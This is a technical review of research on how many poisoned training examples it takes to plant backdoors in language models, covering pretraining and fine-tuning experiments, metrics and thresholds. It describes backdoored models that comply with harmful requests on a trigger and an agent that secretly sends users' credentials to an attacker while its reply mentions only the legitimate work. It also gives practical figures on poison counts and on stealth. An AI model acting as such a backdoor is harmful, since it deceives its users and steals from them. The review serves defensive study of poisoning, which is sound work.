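# How many poisoned examples does a backdoor need? Thresholds in backdoor learning

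## What is a backdoor threshold, and how is it measured?

A backdoor is a behaviour that a machine-learning model learns in training and shows only when a particular feature of the input, the trigger, is present. The trigger can be a phrase or even a date. An attacker without access to the model may be able to plant a backdoor by slipping poisoned examples into its training data. Researchers used to express the number of examples needed as a percentage of the training data, but several recent experiments suggest that an absolute number fits better. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 documents were enough for language models of very different sizes. A backdoor threshold is the number of poisoned examples around which a backdoor goes from usually absent to usually present under stated training conditions.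 It depends heavily on those conditions and on how the examples are counted.

### How a language model trains

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, used to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a stretch of text. In pretraining, the model starts from random weights and learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, much of it from the public web. In fine-tuning, developers train the pretrained model further on a smaller, more selective dataset, such as harmful requests paired with refusals.

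Training works in much the same way at both stages. The training program takes a batch of examples, measures the model's prediction error, works out which direction to move each weight to reduce that error, and moves all the weights slightly in those directions. This update is called a gradient step. The learning rate multiplies the size of the move, so a high learning rate lets one batch change the model more. A full pass through the data is an epoch. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives the case of 1,000 examples in batches of 50, which make 20 steps per epoch. Since each step pools the errors of a whole batch, a poisoned example shares its step with any clean examples in the same batch.

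Updating every weight takes a lot of compute and memory, so many people fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. For a weight matrix *W* with 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns, or 4 million numbers, LoRA learns a correction *BA*, where *B* is 2,000 by *r* and *A* is *r* by 2,000. With a rank *r* of 16, the add-on has 64,000 numbers. The rank limits what the add-on can store, so a careful statement of a threshold has to include it among the conditions.

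A checkpoint is a copy of the model that developers save partway through training, and testing a series of checkpoints shows when a behaviour appeared. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, so comparing runs that differ only in seed shows how much of a result is due to chance. In Lelle (2026), *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, the seed sets the starting values of the LoRA weights, the order of the data and the choice of which examples to poison.

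### Poisoned examples and triggers

The glossary of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, defines data poisoning as an attack in which the adversary controls part of the training data. To plant a backdoor, the adversary uses that data to pair a trigger with a behaviour.

For example, in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) fine-tuned a small model to answer factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, a short phrase preceded the question and the target answer agreed with the user, right or wrong. The resulting model answers ordinary questions as well as before, but repeats the user's mistake when the phrase precedes the question. A tester who didn't know the phrase would have to guess it to trigger this behavior.

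A trigger can look ordinary. In *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), it is the year given in the system message, the background text that precedes a conversation. The clean examples are the same conversations with an earlier year and without the unwanted behaviour. In this kind of experiment, the clean data therefore trains the model not to produce the behaviour when the trigger is missing. A backdoor that stays inactive on inputs without the trigger is called a conditional backdoor.

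### Four ways to count poison

Four different quantities can answer the question of how much poison a model received, and papers do not always keep them apart.

The poison count is the number of distinct poisoned examples in the training data. The number of exposures is how many times the model trains on a poisoned example, so one example repeated over three epochs gives three exposures. A third measure is the number of gradient steps that include any poison, which can be much smaller than the number of exposures if many poisoned examples are in the same batch. The poison share is the fraction of all the training data that is poisoned. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) uses the formula *M*/*N*, for *M* poisoned examples out of *N*; for pretraining, researchers usually count tokens instead.

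Sometimes three of these measures coincide. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages when a trigger appeared, they used batches of one example and a single epoch. Fifty poisoned examples therefore meant 50 exposures and 50 poisoned steps, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. Only the poisoned share changed, from 5% of the smaller dataset to 0.05% of the larger one.

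In most set-ups, the number of poisoned examples differs from the number of times the model sees one and from the number of training steps that include one. If the data is well shuffled and a fraction *p* of the examples is poisoned, a step with a batch of *b* examples includes at least one poisoned example with probability roughly 1 − (1 − *p*)^*b*. Lelle's runs took 200 steps with batches of 16, so the model saw 3,200 examples in all, counting repeats. With 25 poisoned examples added to 546 clean ones, it saw each example about 5.6 times. This gives about 140 exposures to poisoned examples, which the formula predicts will be spread over about half of the 200 steps. The table shows the same calculation for other runs.

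| Training run | Poison count | Exposures | Steps with poison | Poison share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining, 600 million parameters | 250 | 250 | at most 250 | 0.0035% of tokens |
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining, 13 billion parameters | 250 | 250 | at most 250 | 0.00016% of tokens |
| Lelle, 25 poisoned and 546 clean examples | 25 | about 140 | about 100 | 4.4% of examples |
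| Pallakonda and colleagues, 750 poisoned and 795 clean | 750 | 1,500 | about 97 (all) | 49% of examples |
| Pallakonda and colleagues, 750 poisoned and 3,181 clean | 750 | 1,500 | about 246 (nearly all) | 19% of examples |

In the two pretraining rows, the poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. Souly and colleagues trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter (a parameter is one weight), a ratio known as Chinchilla-optimal after the study that proposed it. The 600-million-parameter model was therefore trained on about 12 billion tokens and the 13-billion-parameter model on about 260 billion. The poisoned tokens make up about 0.0035% of the smaller model's training data and 0.00016% of the larger model's.

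The choice of unit matters to an attacker because a fixed percentage of the training data means more poisoned documents for a larger model. Earlier work on pretraining assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1% of the data. At 1,680 tokens per document, that would be about 7,000 documents for the smaller model and about 155,000 for the larger. Anthropic, which took part in the experiment, called the percentage assumption unrealistic for this reason.

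In the *SilentCall* rows, adding clean data to lower the poisoned share also raises the number of poisoned gradient steps. Pallakonda and colleagues trained for two epochs in batches of 32, so 750 poisoned examples always give 1,500 exposures. More clean data spreads those exposures over more steps, and because nearly every batch still contains some poison, the number of poisoned steps rises from about 97 to about 246. Packing the poison together has the opposite effect. In one side experiment, Souly and colleagues gave a 6.9-billion-parameter model batches of 1,024 sequences, all of them poisoned. Four such batches give 4,096 exposures in only 4 gradient steps. "A fixed number of examples" and "a fixed number of steps" are therefore different hypotheses, and an experiment can separate them only if it varies one while holding the other fixed.

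### Testing for a backdoor

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered test inputs on which the model shows the backdoor behaviour. Khilar's backdoored models come close to 100%. But a high ASR alone is weak evidence of a backdoor. If the behaviour is agreeing with the user, a model that always agreed, with or without the trigger, would also score 100% despite having no backdoor.

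Researchers therefore run the same test without the trigger. They use "clean accuracy" for two slightly different measures. Khilar uses it for the share of ordinary questions that the model answers correctly, which was about 88%. Souly and colleagues use it for the share of untriggered outputs that don't show the backdoor behaviour, whatever their quality otherwise. Pallakonda and colleagues instead report the false positive rate, the share of untriggered outputs that do show the behaviour. A model can do well on one kind of clean accuracy and poorly on the other, so it matters which one a paper reports.

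A stricter test uses inputs that resemble the trigger without matching it. Souly and colleagues define near-trigger accuracy as the share of these inputs on which the model behaves normally. It measures how precisely the model has learned the trigger condition. Lelle trained a model to react to a citation of one technical document, but at 50 poisoned examples it reacted to citations of other documents in the same series 96% of the time.

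Some backdoor behaviours have to be measured by degree. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes how the field began with classifiers, where success means a wrong label, and needed other measures once models wrote free text. In their main pretraining experiment, Souly and colleagues trained models to produce gibberish after the trigger and measured it by perplexity, or how improbable a text's tokens are. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. They compared outputs for 300 prompts with and without the trigger and counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50 on average. They chose that figure by looking at the text and judging when it had visibly degraded.

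The number of test prompts limits how low an ASR can be detected. Lelle measured ASR on 60 prompts. A model trained with no poison scored 1.7%, which is one prompt out of 60 and presumably an ordinary mistake. Even a score of zero out of 60 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%, at 95% confidence. Pallakonda and colleagues used 1,000 triggered prompts, so a score of zero in their test would lower that upper bound to about 0.3%.

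ASR also depends on the number of attempts allowed per prompt. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports ASR both for a single attempt and for 32 attempts, where one success is enough. If a model shows the behaviour on 2% of attempts, and attempts are independent, its ASR is 2% by the first measure and 1 − 0.98³², or about 48%, by the second.

### Three meanings of "threshold"

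People who talk about a threshold may be making any of three claims about how ASR changes with the poison count when all other training conditions are fixed.

The strongest claim about thresholds is that a backdoor needs a hard minimum number of poisoned examples. A model trained on fewer would learn nothing about the backdoor and would score the same as a clean model on any test for it.

A weaker claim is that the graph rises steeply but smoothly. Every poisoned example has some effect, but most of the visible change occurs within a narrow range of counts. The "threshold" is then a convenient point in that range, such as the count at which half the attempts succeed.

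The threshold may instead depend on the test, as the number of poisoned examples at which a particular measurement first detects the behaviour. Many experiments use greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable next token. If there are two possible answers, the probability of the attacker's answer could rise steadily from 1% to 49% without changing the output. At 51% the output changes, so gradual learning appears on the graph as a sudden jump.

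Lelle's results show that a coarse sweep can make a gradual rise look like a hard minimum. A first sweep, with one run at each count, gave an ASR of 1.7% at 10 poisoned examples and 100% at 25, with nothing measured in between. Lelle then trained three runs at every count from 15 to 24, and the average ASR rose from 31% at 15 to 56% at 19 and 92% at 23, with a dip at 22. Lelle names three cut-offs: 15 examples for a statistically detectable effect, 19 for success about half the time, and 23 for reliable success. Each can fairly be called a threshold. Because the finer sweep started at 15, it does not show where between 10 and 15 the rise begins, or whether it begins abruptly.

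If each run jumped from 0 to 100% at a different number of poisoned examples, depending on the seed, the average over many runs would still rise smoothly. The spread between runs helps distinguish this from a gradual rise within each run. At 19 examples, Lelle's three runs had a mean of 56% and a standard deviation of only about 5 percentage points, so each model was itself near the middle of the range.

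The measured threshold also depends on the cut-off for success. Pallakonda and colleagues count a backdoor as installed in a run if its ASR is at least 90%. Lelle's average of 73% at 20 examples would fail by that rule but pass with a 50% cut-off. Whether a threshold appears at all can depend on which behaviour is measured. In *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), the poisoned examples trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer harmful requests with a single word of agreement. The rate of that one-word answer rose to nearly 100% between 20 and 50 poisoned examples, while the rate of harmful content stayed near zero.

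The three readings predict different results, so evidence can decide among them. If there is a hard minimum, then trying more prompts, making more attempts and measuring the model's probabilities directly should all reveal no backdoor effect below it. If the effect rises smoothly, it should be weak but detectable at low counts of poisoned examples and grow with the count. If the threshold is a product of the test, it should move whenever the test changes, even though the model stays the same.

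## What happened when models were pretrained with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents?

Researchers had planted backdoors through fine-tuning for several years before anyone published a test on full pretraining runs. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, with poison at random positions in the data. They measured the poison as a share of all tokens, usually 0.1%. They then fine-tuned each model into a chatbot on clean data and tested whether the backdoor remained.

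One of their backdoors made the model write gibberish after the trigger. It worked on up to 100% of prompts, so they used it to look for a minimum, cutting the poisoned share of tokens by a factor of ten at a time. The effect was still clear at 0.001%, but they reported no clear effect at 0.0001%. Another backdoor, meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, had no measurable effect after the later training even at 0.1%. So any minimum depends on the behaviour, or at least on how easily later training removes it.

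Every model in that experiment trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so a 0.001% share was about a million poisoned tokens regardless of model size. The results therefore can't show whether the share or the absolute amount mattered. Souly and colleagues designed their experiment to separate the two.

### The 72 models

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, for eight combinations of model and dataset size. They trained each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data, and used three random seeds for each, which made 72 models in total.

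The target behaviour was again gibberish, because it shows up in a model fresh from pretraining and so let Souly and colleagues test checkpoints throughout each run. They could not have done this with a backdoor for harmful compliance, because a model with no safety training will continue a harmful text even without a backdoor. At each checkpoint they ran the perplexity test and counted the attack as a success if perplexity rose by more than 50.

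None of the eight combinations acquired the backdoor with 100 poisoned documents, but all of them did with 250 or 500. In those runs, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at the end of training, so raising the cut-off from 50 to as much as 200 would not change how the finished runs are classified. In Anthropic's charts of the same runs, perplexity without the trigger stayed between about 10 and 50, so the backdoored models wrote normally when the trigger was absent.

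The failures at 100 documents help rule out a fixed minimum share of poisoned data. In the half-size dataset of the 600-million-parameter model, 100 documents made up about 0.0028% of the tokens, and the backdoor failed. In the double-size dataset for a model of the same size, 250 documents made up a smaller share, about 0.0018%, and the backdoor succeeded. The 13-billion-parameter model acquired the backdoor at 0.00016%, about a seventeenth of the share that failed in the half-size dataset.

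### Counting the documents seen so far

A run with 500 poisoned documents also provides evidence about smaller counts, because the model has seen only 100 of them at one point in training and only 250 at a later point. If the count determines whether the backdoor works, the backdoor should have little effect after 100 documents and work after 250.

In the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, perplexity after the trigger stayed low until the model had trained on about 100 to 125 poisoned documents. It then rose steeply, reaching roughly 450 to 600 by 200 to 300 documents. The rise began at roughly 100 to 200 documents in the 2-billion-parameter model and 150 to 250 in the smallest. So after 250 documents, the backdoor had more or less its full effect in the larger models, while perplexity was probably still rising in the smallest. In the larger models, perplexity began to rise at nearly the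 same counts in the 250-document runs as in the 500-document runs, although the poison was spread half as densely through the data.

The larger models trained with 100 poisoned documents may have been a couple of dozen documents short of learning the backdoor. By the end of training, they had seen nearly as many poisoned documents as the runs with more poison had seen when those runs began to show the behaviour.

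Increasing the number of poisoned documents from 250 to 500 did not make the backdoor stronger. In the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, triggered perplexity ended near 370 with 500 documents, no higher than with 250.

The horizontal axis of these curves shows the *expected* number of poisoned documents seen. Because the documents are placed randomly, the actual number a fifth of the way through a 500-document run is 100 give or take about 9, which makes it harder to tell where the climb starts. In the 13-billion-parameter runs with 500 poisoned documents, the 250th arrives after about 130 billion tokens. In the runs with 250, the last one arrives near the end of training, at about 260 billion. The two sets of runs therefore differ in how much clean data the model has seen by then, and probably in the learning rate too. Their close agreement is evidence that the count matters, but a checkpoint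 from a longer run only approximates a run planned and finished with that many poisoned documents.

The curves also look abrupt partly because they show perplexity, which is the exponential of the average surprise per token. Equal steps in surprise become larger and larger steps in perplexity, such as from 20 to 54 to 148 to 403. On a chart that goes up to 800, the first of those steps is barely visible and the last takes up about a third of the height. If a model's triggered output became more random at a steady pace, its curve would look flat at first and then rise sharply. The curves are therefore compatible with a smooth rise in randomness, and plotting the logarithm of perplexity would better test whether anything sudden happens near 100 documents.

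A rise of 50 in average perplexity over the 300 prompts could mean slightly worse text on every prompt, or gibberish on a tenth of them and normal text on the rest. Zhang and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by counting the outputs with perplexity above 100.

The smallest model's triggered perplexity was already between 200 and 350 at the first checkpoints, then fell to between 50 and 100 before beginning the climb described above. The model had seen very little poison by then, so the early peak is presumably the response of a barely trained model to an unfamiliar string. A rise of 50 is therefore evidence of a backdoor only once the model can produce coherent text.

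### What three counts can locate

In the finished runs, the transition falls above 100 documents and at or below 250. These runs don't show where in that range it falls or how steep it is. With 150 documents, for example, which no finished run tested, the backdoor might appear with some seeds and not others. The checkpoints suggest that the transition is in the lower part of the range for the larger models, subject to the reservations above.

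The paper's title calls the requirement "near-constant", but testing only 100, 250 and 500 documents could have hidden some growth. If the smallest model had needed 101 documents and the largest 250, the finished runs would have had the same results. Model size grows about 22-fold across the experiment, so the requirement could have grown as roughly the 0.3 power of model size without changing any of those results. That is still far slower than proportional growth, which would have put the requirement for the largest model above 2,000 documents. If anything, the checkpoints suggest the opposite trend, because the smallest model needed the most poison.

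In the main runs, larger models were also trained on more clean data. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, so if extra clean data makes a backdoor harder to learn, the two effects could cancel and produce a flat line by coincidence. To check this, Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller sizes with half and double the clean data. In both, the climb began at about the same number of poisoned documents across this fourfold range, so extra clean data seems to have little effect at those sizes. They did no such runs at 7 or 13 billion parameters.

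All 72 models also learned the same simple behaviour, producing gibberish. Gibberish has no content to get right, so a model only has to learn when to produce it. Souly and colleagues also tested a switch from English to German, but they did so by resuming the training of an existing model. Anthropic said it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as inserting flaws into code.

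### A smaller replication

The Alan Turing Institute's *Replication Guide* describes a repeat of the 250-document experiment on a model with 190 million parameters, less than a third of the smallest size in the original. The repeat used a different model family and different training text, but it is not an independent check because the institute took part in the original work. The model trained on 3.8 billion tokens, or 20 per parameter, as in the original. Based on figures in the institute's *t0-training* repository, the poison came to about 190,000 tokens, or 0.005% of the data.

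The trigger raised this model's perplexity from 50 to 966. In a clean model of the same size, it raised perplexity only from 49 to 58, so an odd string alone has a small effect, well short of the cut-off. The result shows that 250 documents also succeeded in a smaller model, with 190 million parameters. The replication doesn't narrow the range for the threshold, because it includes only one poisoned pretraining run and none with 100 documents.

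The replication also shows why perplexity without the trigger has to be reported. In a separate test, the institute trained the finished clean model on only poisoned documents. The trigger then raised perplexity by about 81,000, which counts as a success under the rule of 50. But perplexity without the trigger had also risen to about 12,700, so the model was badly damaged on ordinary text too and did not have a clean conditional backdoor.

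It is less clear whether these backdoors survive later training. When the institute fine-tuned its poisoned model on ordinary instruction data, the rise shrank from 916 to 540 with 58,000 examples and to 301 with 150,000, still well above 50. Zhang and colleagues also found that gibberish backdoors survive, but Souly and colleagues report in an appendix that their pretraining attacks did not persist through post-training. A threshold measured at the end of pretraining may therefore underestimate how many poisoned documents it takes to backdoor the model people actually use.

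### A backdoor that 250 documents did not install

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* studies a more demanding behaviour, in which the backdoor makes an agent issue one particular harmful command. The researchers pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then trained each to act as an agent that writes terminal commands. All later training used clean data, so the backdoor had to survive fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

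The best-known result is an ASR of about 92% over 32 attempts per prompt, for the 4-billion-parameter model with 0.1% poison. On a single attempt, that model's ASR is 50.9%. The gap is proportionally larger in the smaller models. ASR drops from 51.9% over 32 attempts to 10.9% on a single attempt at 1.7 billion parameters, and from 13.1% to 0.7% at 0.6 billion.

Those figures are for a trigger of ordinary-looking text that could occur in a user's own request. With a rare string as the trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model reached only 10.5% over 32 attempts. Changing the style of the poisoned documents mattered even more, lowering the largest model's result from 92.7% to 3.2% at the same share and with the ordinary trigger. A poison count therefore means little without a description of the documents.

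The paper lists 50,000 documents for a share of 0.01%, or about 200 tokens per document. At that length, a share of 0.1% is about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as the 250 that were enough for gibberish. The main runs used 100 billion tokens at every model size, as Zhang and colleagues had done, so the count and share of poisoned documents were the same for all three sizes. ASR rose with model size while the poison and clean data stayed the same, so this result can't show whether a model needs more poison when its dataset grows.

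According to the abstract, ASR also stays positive at a poisoning rate of 0.0005%. That result is for the rare-string trigger, so it isn't part of the curve that reaches 92%. It comes from one run with 2,500 poisoned documents, in which the model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 14 of 1,000 prompts (1.4%). The rate per attempt was 0.07%. The same model never issued the command on those tasks without the trigger, and clean models never issued it at all, so the poison probably had some effect, though few people would call it an installed backdoor.

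The appendix contains runs closer to those of Souly and colleagues, with datasets that grow with the model from 15 to 40 to 100 billion tokens. The table combines these runs with the main results. Each figure is the finished agent's ASR over 32 attempts, in percent.

| Model and trigger | 250 documents | 2,500 | 50,000 | About 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, rare string | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
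| 1.7 billion, rare string | 0.0 | not tested | 20.8 | 4.0 |
| 4 billion, rare string | not tested | 1.4 | 0.8 | 10.5 |
| 0.6 billion, ordinary text | 0.0 | 0.0 | not tested | 13.1 |
| 1.7 billion, ordinary text | 0.0 | 0.0 | not tested | 51.9 |
| 4 billion, ordinary text | 0.0 | not tested | not tested | 92.7 |

The last column shows averages over three seeds, each with 100 billion tokens of training data. The other columns show single runs on the scaled datasets.

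The result was zero in all five runs with 250 documents. These documents were much shorter than those used by Souly and colleagues, so 250 of them contained only about 50,000 poisoned tokens, compared with 420,000 in Souly's 250. The runs with 2,500 documents are a fairer comparison by token count, and their results stayed at 1.4% or below.

This is consistent with the gibberish result, since the behaviour is different and the test comes after much more clean training. The model may never have learned the command from 250 documents, or it may have learned it and then lost it. It is hard to tell which from tests straight after pretraining, because a model that hasn't yet learned the chat format rarely issues the command in response to a request. With the rare string and 500,000 documents, the 4-billion-parameter model issued the command on only 0.4% of prompts at that stage, compared with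 13.1% after fine-tuning.

The results in the table are also less orderly than one would expect from a simple threshold. With the rare string, the 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 20.8% with 50,000 poisoned documents, while three runs of the same model size with 500,000 averaged 4.0%, and none exceeded 9.4%. The success rate was therefore about five times higher with a tenth as many poisoned documents, which made up a quarter as large a share of the data. The smaller dataset may have contributed, or the difference may be luck. The random seed certainly matters, since the three 1.7-billion-parameter runs with the ordinary trigger ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. With that much spread, single runs aren't enough to locate a threshold for this behaviour, though they suggest it is far above 250 documents.

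### Larger models

The evidence on model size is mixed. The number of poisoned documents needed for the gibberish backdoor hardly changes with model size, while the agentic backdoor gets stronger as the model grows. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), which tested models from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, reports that a different kind of poisoning had less lasting effect in larger models. This poisoning was meant to make a model prefer one named entity over another in every context, so it involved no trigger and no backdoor. After instruction tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while the models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%.

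That experiment shows no sign of a minimum either. In the smallest model, before instruction tuning, the preference for the favoured entity rose by 3.0 percentage points at a share of 0.001%, 9.5 at 0.01% and 18.6 at 0.1%. One likely reason no minimum appears is that the test compares the probabilities of two answers, so it can detect a slight shift that would rarely change what the model writes.

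The largest model in any of these experiments has 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The models of Souly and colleagues and the Qwen3 agents are also all dense, meaning that every token passes through all the main layers of weights. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks. Neither experiment tests how this routing affects the number of poisoned documents needed. The number could go up if the poisoned documents are spread over different experts, because each expert would get fewer exposures, but it might stay the same if the trigger always leads to the same few experts.

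## How many poisoned examples does fine-tuning need, and how sharp is the change?

Fine-tuning takes much less compute than pretraining, so researchers can test far more poison counts than the three in the main pretraining runs. Their thresholds range from about six poisoned examples to about a thousand. In controlled comparisons, factors such as model size explain part of that range. The widest gap is between classifiers that output one wrong word and agents that carry out a hidden action, and several explanations for it have not been tested.

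### Harmful compliance and language switching

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed them. Each training set contained ordinary instructions, harmful requests with refusals, and poisoned examples, in which a harmful request followed by the trigger got a harmful answer. The training sets ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They trained every model for one epoch in batches of 32 and took the median of five runs at each setting.

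ASR rose with the poison count along nearly the same curve at every dataset size. The paper summarises the results with the equation ASR = 0.86 · *n*^(−0.86^*β*), where *n* is the size of the dataset and *β* is the number of poisoned examples. For a dataset of 10,000, ASR passes 10% at about 10 poisoned examples, 50% at 19 and 80% at 32, before levelling off at 86%. Going from 10% to 80% therefore takes about three times as many poisoned examples, and the curve has no sudden jump. The number needed to reach 50% rises only from about 17 in a dataset of 1,000 to about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. However, these figures come from a smooth equation found by an automated search over formulas, and the paper warns that many other functions could behave similarly over the same range.

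The backdoor could also be specific to its trigger. One model, trained on 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all those that didn't. It behaved normally on 93% of requests containing a phrase similar to the trigger.

The researchers always included as many refusals without the trigger as poisoned examples, so a run with 50 poisoned examples also had 50 close counterexamples. The curve therefore shows the effect of adding matched pairs, not how many poisoned examples a backdoor would need without the counterexamples.

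When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German, ASR passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples in datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. A hundredfold increase in data therefore less than doubled the number needed, if it increased it at all. Most of these results come from two runs each, and those for the largest dataset come from only one. For the smallest dataset, the researchers added a third run at 30 to 60 poisoned examples because the results varied most there, as expected near a threshold.

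GPT-3.5 Turbo, when also trained to comply with harmful requests, needed more poisoned examples than Llama did. OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning service, so the difference could come from the model's size, the learning rate or the use of LoRA.

### A hidden action by an agent

Pallakonda and colleagues found a much higher threshold for a backdoor in an agent that handles software-engineering requests. When the system message contains the trigger year, the agent issues the command the user's request calls for and a second one that sends the user's credentials to the attacker. Its reply mentions only the legitimate work.

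They fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 161 times, varying the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and, separately, the number of clean examples from 795 to 3,181, with four seeds per combination near the transition. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached 90% ASR, their threshold for an installed backdoor, even with the smallest clean set, where 750 poisoned examples would make up 49% of the data. Successful runs became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. The table groups the same runs by poison share.

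| Poison share | Runs | Backdoor installed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 18 | 0 | 0% |
| 15–25% | 29 | 2 | 7% |
| 25–35% | 48 | 22 | 46% |
| 35–45% | 17 | 6 | 35% |
| 45–55% | 25 | 12 | 48% |
| 55–65% | 20 | 17 | 85% |
| 65–100% | 4 | 4 | 100% |

Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned examples matters, not their share of the dataset, partly because the success rate dips when the share is 35–45%. The dip is weak evidence because that row has only 17 runs, so the difference between success rates of 35% and 46% could easily be chance. Otherwise, the success rate climbs with the share. The failure of all runs with fewer than 750 poisoned examples is more convincing, because just under 750 examples is a large share of the smallest datasets.

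Even 2,000 poisoned examples did not guarantee a backdoor. Four runs with 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples, differing only in their seed, had ASRs of 99.7%, 99.6%, 88.6% and 23.1%. Their final training losses (the average prediction error on the training data) were all around 0.28 and within 0.007 of each other, so a developer could not have told from the loss which runs had acquired the backdoor. The four runs used the same poisoned examples, so the likely causes of the spread are the starting weights of the LoRA add-on and the order of the data.

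According to the paper, the poison count determines whether the backdoor installs, not how strong it is afterwards. This is partly because a backdoor counts as installed only at 90% or above, so installed backdoors can't differ by more than 10 percentage points. The runs at 88.6% and 23.1% both count as failures.

Clean data affected whether the backdoor fired only on its trigger. With at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 installed backdoors fired on no more than 2% of untriggered prompts. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 did. Many of the others also sent the credentials on ordinary requests, which makes them easy to catch. The next table sorts the installed backdoors by the number of clean examples.

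| Clean examples | Installed backdoors | Conditional (at most 2% false positives) | Median false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 795 | 11 | 0 | 94% |
| 1,193 | 10 | 1 | 86% |
| 1,591 | 7 | 3 | 13% |
| 1,988 | 7 | 6 | 0.5% |
| 2,386 | 5 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 3,181 | 23 | 23 | 0.3% |

The paper describes the boundary as a ratio of one clean example to each poisoned one, but a fixed minimum number of clean examples fits the table even better. With 1,988 or more clean examples, 34 of 35 installed backdoors were conditional, compared with 4 of 28 with fewer. A model may therefore need a minimum number of clean examples to learn when not to act, somewhere below 2,000 in this set-up. This is tentative because a cut-off chosen after seeing the results tends to fit them well, and 23 of the 35 backdoors come from the largest clean set.

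Pallakonda and colleagues acknowledge several limits of the sweep. Four seeds are too few to estimate the chance of success at any one combination. If two of four runs succeed, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. Success also didn't rise steadily with the poison count, which they attribute to differences between seeds after checking their files and training runs for errors. The number of gradient steps grew with the dataset, and the sweep covers only one behaviour in one size of model. The figure of 750 is best read as roughly the lowest poison count at which any run succeeded. With more seeds, a few runs might succeed below it.

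### A larger model that needs less poison

The behaviour in Lelle's experiments is far simpler. The model labels each prompt as either ordinary or a prompt injection, which is an input with instructions meant to hijack a language model. The backdoor makes the model output one wrong word, labelling an injection as ordinary when the trigger comes before it. The threshold of around 20 poisoned examples described earlier is for the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, a model family from Alibaba.

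Lelle then repeated the experiment on the 7-billion-parameter version with the same data, trigger, LoRA rank and number of steps. Averaged over three seeds, ASR was 6% at 3 poisoned examples, 26% at 5, 66% at 7, 85% at 10 and 96% at 15. The halfway point fell from between 18 and 19 examples to about 6. At 5 examples, one seed of the larger model reached 58%, while the smaller model scored zero in its single run.

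This is the clearest controlled evidence on model size in fine-tuning, and it suggests that the larger model needs about a third as much poison. But it covers only one pair of models and one task. Part of the effect could also come from the LoRA add-on, which has more weights in the larger model at the same rank because the matrices it corrects are larger. Souly and colleagues cite earlier work by Dillon Bowen and others that also found larger models easier to poison. Any such trend was slight in the pretraining runs.

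A test on Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters gave much less consistent results. At 25 poisoned examples, where the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 100%, one Llama seed stayed at about 30% while the other two mostly scored between 70% and 97%. Llama's slightly smaller size or its different model family could be responsible. Llama also learned a different trigger from the same examples. The Qwen model reacted to citations of one series of technical documents, while Llama reacted to almost any opening that began with the trigger phrase's first word.

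Lelle attributes much of the variation between runs near the threshold to which examples the seed selects for poisoning. That may be right, but the seed also sets the starting weights and the order of the data, so these runs can't show how much each contributes. In the agent runs, large differences arose even between runs with identical poisoned examples.

### Where success rises gradually

An attack can also strengthen gradually over a wide range of numbers of poisoned examples. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (Kirci and Gursoy, 2025) studies attacks in which every poisoned example carries its correct label. For instance, to make a classifier label negative film reviews as positive, the attacker adds the trigger only to positive reviews. Since the rest of the text already accounts for the label, learning the trigger reduces the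 training error only a little.

The experiments with a Biblical writing style as the trigger covered poison shares from 0.5% to 10% in three datasets. On 7,703 comments labelled for hate speech, the attack success rate (ASR) rose from zero to 60% as the number of poisoned examples increased from about 39 to 770. On 6,920 sentences from film reviews, ASR also kept rising up to the 10% share, though more slowly above 5%, or about 346 examples. On long film reviews, by contrast, ASR was already close to 100% at a share of 1% or 2%, which is 225 to 450 examples.

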